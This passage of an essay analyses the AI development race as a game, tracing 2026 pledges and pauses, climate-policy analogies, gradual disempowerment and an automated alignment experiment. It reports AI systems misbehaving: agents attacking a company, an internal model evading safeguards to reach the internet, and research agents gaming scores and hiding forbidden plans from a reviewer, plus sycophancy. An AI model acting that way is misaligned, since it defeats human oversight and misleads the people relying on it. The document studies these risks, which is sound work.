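If the danger is as great as some developers have said, free riding cannot be the whole explanation for the race. Disagreement about the risk may matter more. Suppose L is 40 again, and one developer thinks going fast adds 10 percentage points of risk while the other thinks it adds 5. The first expects to lose 4 and gain 3 by going fast, so it is careful. The second expects to lose only 2 for the same gain, so it goes fast. If the first developer is right, the second ends with an average of 4 when it could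 have had 5, and it reduces its careful rival's average to −2.

In that case better evidence would change the optimistic developer's behaviour, because the developer is harming itself by mistake. An oil company, by contrast, can accept every figure in an IPCC report and still gain by selling oil. With more than two developers, however, the most optimistic one sets the pace, and optimism is also the most profitable belief. Gardiner's warning about moral corruption, that people who benefit from delay will accept weak arguments for it, also applies here.

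A developer may also fear losing to a particular rival for reasons other than profit. Suppose each developer values falling behind at −4 instead of 2. Restraint is still better against a careful rival if L exceeds 30. Going fast against a fast rival now gains 9, so restraint is better in that case only if L exceeds 90. When L is between 30 and 90, each developer does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. An agreement would hold without penalties as long as each side could see that the other was keeping it.

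### Whether AI is a harder case than climate

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, uses similar games and reaches a gloomier conclusion. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. The post argues that overfishing and climate change begin as traps but become stag hunts as the damage mounts, because nobody profits from an empty sea and countries that deal with one another for decades can punish cheats. It predicts no such shift for AGI, because the leader's advantage grows instead of running out, the race may have only one round, and rivals cannot see one another's failures.

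This is too hopeful about the climate. Each country bears only a small share of the damage it does, and decades of visible warming have not changed that. The argument about AI depends on a condition that the post points out. The prize for racing is worth having only if the winner can control what it has built, and for a racer that doubted this, the game would become more like a stag hunt. But the prize can drive a race even if it isn't real, as long as the people making the decisions believe in it.

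The post suggests that shared evidence of AI systems failing could change those beliefs. Something like that happened a year later, after OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company in July 2026.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. By June, according to the sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, it had made another pledge, to slow down only if every rival did the same. The post called this "a pledge that never has to be kept". Conditional promises like these make sense in a stag hunt, but if every developer makes one, they can all keep racing without breaking their word.

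In July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the research that produces the next generation of AI, and because the July attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

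Amodei thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee.
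2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second step may need help from governments, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. For example, an agreement between rivals to release AI models more slowly might break competition law.

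The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Endorsements are cheap, so the companies' later actions are better evidence. That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. The pause followed an incident in which an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

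Anthropic acted without such a trigger. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its own defences against theft. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The company also began experimenting with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on more capable models. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) said that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

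Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay might set Anthropic back against its competitors, but it would probably have a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research would continue. He thought this estimate was slightly low.

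The waiting period could slow progress more. If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later in Lifland's model, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait, at first for 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a highly uncertain model, but the ranking is plausible, because a waiting period slows the loop in which AI improves AI each time a new model is developed, whereas a late start to one training run slows it only once.

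### Competition over safety

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can improve its rivals by competing with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives an example from hiring. If a new recruit chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

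In the game, this would raise the profit from being careful. If the careful developer earned 6 against a fast rival instead of 2, because talented staff and cautious customers preferred it, going fast would earn 1 less than being careful, even before counting the risk. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races this way, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate.

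Investors may be another reason to look careful. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay, and rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. *Same Song, New Ticker* admits that an unrelated change to stock indexes could explain the rise, but notes that investors did not treat the six-week delay as a cost. The company had also disclosed the delay as a business risk in a document for investors in October. A false statement in such a document could have legal consequences, so the disclosure is evidence in Anthropic's favour that the delay was real.

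### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

A stronger objection in the same post is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Scientists could sample the air to catch a country that broke the Montreal Protocol, but they can't detect a training run that way.

OpenAI writes that it increasingly makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In a stag hunt, where each player does best to cooperate only if the others do, that uncertainty is enough to keep everyone racing. Evaluators who work inside the companies could help by checking whether a training run had started or whether staff were using a new model before its waiting period had ended. Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators. This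 would reassure rivals only if the evaluators could report a broken promise and the other companies let them in too.

Developers would also need a common measure of how far each has progressed. OpenAI proposes perplexity, used alongside other tests, and has begun to publish its own progress on it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the word that comes next a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company could not go past an agreed level until it had shown that its safeguards were sufficient, and at the first level it would have to show that people could still monitor the model.

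A published perplexity score would make secret racing somewhat harder, but perplexity is a poor measure of danger. Two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in what they can do, depending on their later training and tools. The score also depends on the test text, so companies would have to agree on a secret test set or trust someone to keep one.

### Voluntary rules at home and talks with China

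On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Each company has since accepted a deadline of the end of 2026 to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

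The accord resembles the Paris Agreement more than the Montreal Protocol, since companies can leave it without penalty. But its signatories include most of the leading American developers and the main supplier of their chips, so a law with the same content would need to cover only a handful of companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want binding rules. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, would let the government block a model's release, or even its training, if the model posed an unacceptable risk. He would also let states pass stricter laws and leave AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. DuPont likewise came to support international controls on CFCs in 1986, when it could see that regulation was likely and that its competitors would face the same limits.

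No American law would bind Chinese developers. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). That would be worthwhile, but it does not limit how fast either country builds more capable systems.

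Days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Supporters of these controls, including Amodei and Mowshowitz, think they help preserve an American lead, which gives American companies time to be careful. But a country could escape Montreal's trade rules by joining the treaty, while the chip controls apply to China however safely its developers behave. They may slow China down, but they give it no reason to accept limits. Offering to relax some controls if China accepted limits and inspections would be closer to what worked for ozone, but it would help a rival if the inspections failed.

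How much this matters depends on how long a slowdown needs to be. Amodei rejects a full stop because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he believes that with the right choices the risks can become "very small". Lifland believes that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly if China refuses. The two disagree largely about the size and duration of the danger, as one would expect from the game.

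### Lessons from climate policy

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post from soon after the 2023 call for a pause, recommends approaching AI with the patience of the climate movement. In 1975 solar panels cost roughly 400 times as much as they did when the post appeared, and few of today's climate solutions were practical. Campaigners still built organisations and relationships with politicians, and these were ready when the technology improved. The post also predicts that a patchwork of standards, subsidies and mandates will achieve more than one elegant policy, because carbon prices have proved hard to enact and full of loopholes where they exist.

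The advice to prepare has proved sound, since evaluators and policy groups already had proposals to offer when AI companies began to ask for regulation in 2026. The advice to be patient is harder to defend now that Amodei measures the time before serious danger in months.

Wind and solar power can now beat fossil fuels on price, so even people who don't care about the climate buy them. The same post argues that safe AI is unlikely ever to have such an advantage over unsafe AI, and this may be the biggest obstacle to copying climate policy. The argument is only partly right, because customers will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files, and safety research can make agents more reliable. But customers have little reason to pay extra for protection against a loss of control that may come years later and affect everyone equally.

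*Is AI safety the new climate change?* argues that both fields already have many solutions and mainly lack political will. It quotes Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research and thinks that about 40 measures, none very hard, would probably remove much of the danger of misalignment. If he is right, safer AI today resembles the CFC substitutes of 1980, which chemists knew how to make but companies had no reason to sell. A law could create the demand, as the Montreal Protocol did. Lifland, however, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. On his view, the substitute doesn't exist yet, and a law would have to hold developers back until it did.

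### Who should act

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about who is responsible for 24 AI risks. They rated seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), considering each group's duty to act, its ability to act, and how far it causes the harm. Companies that develop general-purpose AI received a typical rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all of the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored equally high. Members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3 on most risks. One respondent compared this to social media, where people are responsible for sharing falsehoods but platforms are "the best point of intervention".

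The experts therefore believed that someone can be responsible for a harm even when many contribute to it. But on the scale used, they could rate both companies and governments as primarily responsible, so the ratings do not show which should act first, and each can still wait for the other.

Their answers on vulnerability also complicate the two-developer game, which assumed that developers would suffer as much as anyone. The experts judged AI users and the public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but developers moderately to highly vulnerable, mostly because of lawsuits, damaged reputations and new regulation. The survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a company could survive either. So L may be far above 30 for human extinction but well below 30 for a cyberattack that ruins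 other people. Where L is low, a developer that races imposes an externality, as an oil company does, and better evidence about the danger will not be enough to stop it.

The survey gives some reason to think that rules would help. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers or states at 16.6% over five years with no new safeguards, and at about 7% if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. This was one of the largest falls for any risk in the survey. These figures are averages of personal judgements, and the experts may have imagined quite different efforts.

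The experts assigned comparatively little responsibility to the companies that supply chips, data centres and data. It is understandable to blame these companies less, since they do not design the models, but they may be the best place to start enforcement. Governments could control CFCs because a few factories made them, and advanced AI chips also come from very few factories. A regulator can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use much more easily than it can judge from outside how dangerous a model is.

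## Gradual disempowerment: whether society can still correct course

Circuit breakers and the ozone treaty worked because governments had reasons to protect people and the power to do it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could take those reasons away. Krueger is one of the six authors. Their argument doesn't need a sudden takeover or an AI system that plots against anyone. People slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work of running them. The argument has six core claims:

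1. Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They act on them directly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and they also do the work that the systems depend on.
3. If AI does more of that work, both kinds of influence shrink, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
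4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Voting and buying are explicit controls, which people use on purpose. The implicit control in the second claim is easier to overlook, because no large society has ever been without it. A government needs clerks, tax inspectors and soldiers, so it has to keep enough people healthy, trained and willing. These people can also refuse to act, which armed robots would do only if someone had designed them to. In Leipzig in October 1989, for example, East German security forces let some 70,000 demonstrators march past instead of shooting at them.

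People normally use one system to repair another. If employers treat workers badly, voters can demand a labour law, and if officials are corrupt, journalists can expose them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these remedies at the same time. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money for lobbying, while its former staff have less to spend and can no longer strike. A government that collects its taxes from such companies has less reason to listen to the former staff. AI also produces more of the news and entertainment that shape what people consider normal and whether they think humans should be in charge.

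Each step toward disempowerment can make sense to whoever takes it, as burning coal does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity "to set and reset goals", and its loss as an accumulation of local, often rational decisions to delegate. On that definition, a society could achieve every goal it had set and still lose control because it could no longer change those goals.

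### States that live on oil

Fossil fuels appear in this argument as a source of government revenue. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on payments for a natural resource. A government that needs taxes has to bargain with taxpayers, while one that owns oil wells can pay its police without their consent. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments funded by AI profits would also have little need to bargain with their citizens. Their argument doesn't depend on climate change, and their abstract doesn't mention it.

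*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. It recommends passing the tax before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. It also states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long given citizens public jobs, cheap energy and free health care.

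With that correction, these countries show that people can live fairly well with little say in how they are governed. But a token tax would make governments depend on AI revenue, which is the condition that makes the comparison worrying. The tax would help citizens keep their influence only if they had a secure right to the money.

Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross reported in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil producers in the developing world were about 50% more likely to have autocratic governments than countries without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil or minerals did not make them less democratic. Oil may have been found in many places that already had autocratic rulers, or it may have helped those rulers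 stay in power.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a well-established democracy when companies struck oil there in 1969, and it still is. Countries such as the United States and Germany would likewise enter an AI economy with elections and courts already in place. But Norway still depends on its people, most of whom work outside the oil industry and pay taxes on their wages. Its history shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if nobody needed its citizens' labour.

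### What warming leaves in place

A society harmed by climate change still has voters, workers and courts that can help it correct course. Farmers who lose a harvest can vote for a different government, and judges in The Hague could order the Dutch state to protect the people of Bonaire. Gradual disempowerment would weaken these means of correction along with the rest of human influence.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that people start with 100 units of influence over their institutions and lose 5 a year. A reform takes five years to pass, and they need at least 50 units at the end to pass it. They must start by year five, when they have 75 units left and life may still look fine. If they start in year eight, they will have only 35 units at the final vote, and the reform will fail. Warming would not reduce their influence, so they would still have 100 units in year 13. The same delay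 would add three years of emissions, but it would not defeat the reform.

Nobody has measured the rate of decline or the threshold, and influence might fall for a while and then recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment, that people have lost their influence and that they have no realistic way of getting it back. Evidence for the first condition is not evidence for the second. For example, women in most countries had no vote in 1890 but later won it, partly because their societies depended on their work.

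Climate change also weakens the capacity to respond, though less directly. Laybourn, Throp and Sherman (2023), in *1.5°C – Dead or Alive?*, warned of a "doom loop" in which disasters take up the money and attention that countries need to cut emissions. Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022), in *Storm Autocracies*, found that island countries tended to become less democratic after severe storms. Oil money may also have helped keep in power rulers who now resist climate agreements. Several of the largest state-controlled emitters belong to governments that their citizens can't vote out.

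So the contrast is one of degree. Still, a flood doesn't make its victims unnecessary. Someone has to rebuild the houses, and a government that neglects the victims loses taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the harm is the loss of this dependence on people, whereas political damage is a side effect of climate change.

### Work in 2026

The third claim starts with AI replacing human labour, so early signs might appear in employment data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They also found no widespread displacement, and the title of their update begins with those words.

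The gap is consistent with AI taking over tasks companies used to give beginners. Other causes are possible, since many exposed jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier study from Denmark, found no significant effect of chatbots on workers' earnings or hours.

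Even if AI caused the whole gap, the later steps would still be missing. Governments depend heavily on taxing wages. In the United States, individual income taxes bring in about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about another third. A large, lasting fall in the share of revenue from these taxes would be a better sign of the oil-state problem than unemployment among young programmers. But having fewer beginners could matter in another way, because senior staff start out as junior staff. A company that stops training people may find in fifteen years that nobody can check what its AI systems do.

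*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises the more basic objection that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still better at many jobs, institutions would continue to need them. This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it is less useful as reassurance, because AI has so far kept improving quickly and the slowdowns that companies announced in 2026 lasted only weeks.

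### Whether everyone would lose power

The most detailed published criticism comes from Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that human labour may lose its value but points out that people would still own the companies. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson concludes that wealth would become extremely concentrated but would still belong to people.

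Jan Kulveit replied that ownership and taxes both rely on the state, which would have to be relied on much more than it is now. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. He is right, but a government that confiscated everyone's savings today would lose the cooperation of the people who staff its offices and pay its taxes. If it no longer needed them, it would have less to lose by breaking the same law.

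Kulveit also doubted that people who hold formal power would keep actual control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king no longer decides how to spend the money, as medieval kings largely did. A commenter objected that English kings hardly lost their power gradually, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and James II fled the country. On that reading, an AI equivalent would look more like a violent takeover than a slow drift.

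The commenter has the stronger argument about the seventeenth century. Afterwards the process became quieter. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, though nobody has abolished the power to do so. It seems that a struggle settled who was stronger and disuse then completed the monarchy's loss of power in practice, so the example partly supports both men.

Davidson finds it hardest to believe that the people at the top would lose control. He asks why a few dozen presidents and chief executives would compete so hard that they all lost everything. He thinks there are coherent scenarios in which this happens even though researchers have solved alignment, but guesses that they are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Kulveit answers that leaders often serve their institutions. A government's AI would be aligned with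 the government, and the president might end up as a rubber stamp.

That seems possible for a cautious prime minister in a coalition, but much less so for a dictator or a founder who controls his company's shares. Davidson's scenario is also bad enough for most people. If a few hundred owners kept their power, they could still correct society's course, but everyone else would depend on their goodwill. "No villain" would then be a poor description, because identifiable people would gain from the arrangement and could change it.

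Others question whether the loss would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett noted that the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that few people now regret it. He suggested that a peaceful decline of human power might also be good from an impartial point of view. But the aristocrats became ordinary citizens in societies that needed ordinary citizens, and humans would have no such position to fall back on. Whether AI systems would use the power well depends on what they value.

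### Advisers that tell the truth

There is a strong argument that AI could prevent the harm it threatens to cause. Suppose researchers manage to build honest systems. A minister could ask one whether a new law would leave voters with less influence in twenty years, and get a truthful answer. If two rivals both wanted to stop racing, their systems could search for terms that each would accept. Millions of copies could also work on alignment day and night. Climate change has no equivalent, because burning more coal does not make climate scientists better at their work.

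Davidson adds that gradual problems give people time to learn. He would postpone much of the work until the problems are easier to see and better AI is available to help. In the calculation above, waiting makes sense only if honest advisers would warn people before year five and people would act on the warning.

Climate policy gives a reason to doubt that honest AI advisers would be enough for society to correct course. Governments have had the IPCC's honest assessments of warming for decades but have lacked enough incentive to act on them. AI advisers might do better, since they could explain the consequences to each voter in her own terms and help her organise, but conflicts of interest would remain even if voters understood the consequences better.

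Davidson also makes the best case against his own view. Companies may find that customers prefer assistants that flatter them and their political side. Governments may want systems that justify what they are already doing. The few people who still use truthful AI would warn the rest, who would take the warnings as insults. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, though he still thinks market pressure against the truth is unlikely to be that strong.

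Some evidence supports the concern about gradual disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user was coming to believe false things, adopting values that weren't really hers, or acting against her own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

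Even honest advice can leave people dependent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who consults an AI oracle and becomes easier to influence over time. The model tracks both how well things turn out by her original goals and how much she could still secure by her own choices, whatever the oracle told her. Suppose she could have reached 10 alone. With a benevolent oracle she reaches 12, but after years of relying on it she could guarantee herself only 6. She is better off by 2, but the amount she can secure on her own has fallen by 4, and she will notice that loss only if the advice turns bad.

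Davidson would reply that this is often worthwhile, and that not handing decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, given how selfish and careless people can be. A patient who follows a good doctor makes a similar choice, but can get a second opinion from a doctor who trained elsewhere. If most AI advisers run on three or four models, a fault in one model could mislead a large part of the public in the same way at the same time.

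### Help with reaching agreement

Collective action problems need agreements as well as information, and researchers have tested whether AI can help with those. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in several steps:

1. The members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question.
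2. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the broadest predicted support.
4. The members criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

The researchers tested it with several thousand people in Britain, on topics including Brexit, immigration and climate change. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the discussions left groups less divided. The mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so the comparison was not very demanding.

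In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted more than a million times on one another's ideas for the city, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted the results. The organisers counted 2,370 ideas that at least 80% of voters supported. However, the participants had chosen to take part, and people agree more easily that a town needs more restaurants than on who should pay for them.

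Jarrett and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained language models to stand in for individual members of a discussion and concluded that this was feasible. Such agents could let millions of people take part in negotiations they have no time for. But people would also stop doing one more thing themselves, and it would be hard to notice if an agent slightly misjudged the person it represented in every debate.

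Nobody in these cases had to give up anything valuable. A treaty between AI powers would be different, because each side gains by breaking it. Davidson describes how AI might fail to help here. One country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of another country's AI to confirm that it will keep a promise, and the second country would fear that the inspector was a spy. A well-worded statement doesn't solve this problem. AI may be most helpful where people already want similar things and haven't noticed.

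### AI that repairs AI

The case for self-correction is strongest in alignment research, where a substantial experiment now exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Kirchner works at its maker, Anthropic.

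For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could build on one another's results, but they were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

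The score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The agents had to improve three to five tests at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap they closed on each test. A method that closed 0.9 of the gap on one of two tests and 0.1 on the other scored 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. A method that left any test unimproved scored zero.

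The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, their leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. An automated auditor that held open-ended conversations with the models found improvements for almost every fault.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

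The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as fair. The humans had a single attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat. The experiment does show that agents can search through many decent ideas at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

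A smaller trial comes closer to the future Davidson has in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Davidson thinks moderately aligned AI may become better aligned, because systems good enough to help with alignment would make their successors better at it. The result modestly supports such a loop, though only for the ten faults the trial measured.

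The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing system. Chen and colleagues caught the cheating and excluded the results, but they warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Every fault in the experiment came with a test that could tell success from failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about research where no such test exists, such as judging whether the overall evidence shows that a new system is safe. Agents doing this work might make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, even if no agent is attempting sabotage. The developers would then be confident that a misaligned system was safe and release it, which is much more dangerous than a failed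 repair that everyone can see.

### Repairs and the people who must choose them

Gradual disempowerment is not one of the ten faults. A model could pass every test and still replace a town's workforce, because its owner wanted it to and it did the job well. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that aligning individual systems is not enough. Repairing a model changes its behavior but not what its owner gains by using it.

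We can test this reply on the hundred firms from the first section. Each earned 5 from its harmful action, or 4.9 after subtracting its share of the damage that action caused. Suppose researchers discover a harmless version that costs *c* more, so a firm earns 5 − *c* from it. A firm will switch voluntarily only if *c* is below 0.1, so even research that cuts *c* from 3 to 1 won't change any firm's behaviour.

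But a harmless version gives firms much less reason to fight a binding agreement. The agreement leaves each firm with zero if the only alternative is to abstain, but with 4 if the firm can switch to a harmless version that costs 1. Cheap substitutes helped the ozone treaty in a similar way. So the reply is right that repairs don't spread by themselves unless they are almost free, but wrong if it means that they make no difference to the problem.

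AI companies have commercial reasons both to reduce sycophancy and to keep it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them absurdly. The company had a commercial reason to fix a fault that customers could see. Companies have less commercial reason to remove milder flattery, since just over half of the people in one test described earlier preferred a sycophantic AI to the alternatives. An automated researcher could remove that too, probably in an afternoon, if a company asked it to.

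The position is worse for jobs and political influence. An employer that keeps people in charge of important decisions spends more on wages and acts more slowly, while most of the benefit goes to society at large. No discovery about training methods would make this worthwhile for the employer, whose own share of the benefit is small. A law could, for example by requiring that a person be able to overrule certain automated decisions, as European data protection law already does in some cases. Legislators would have to pass it while they still need the votes of the people it protects.
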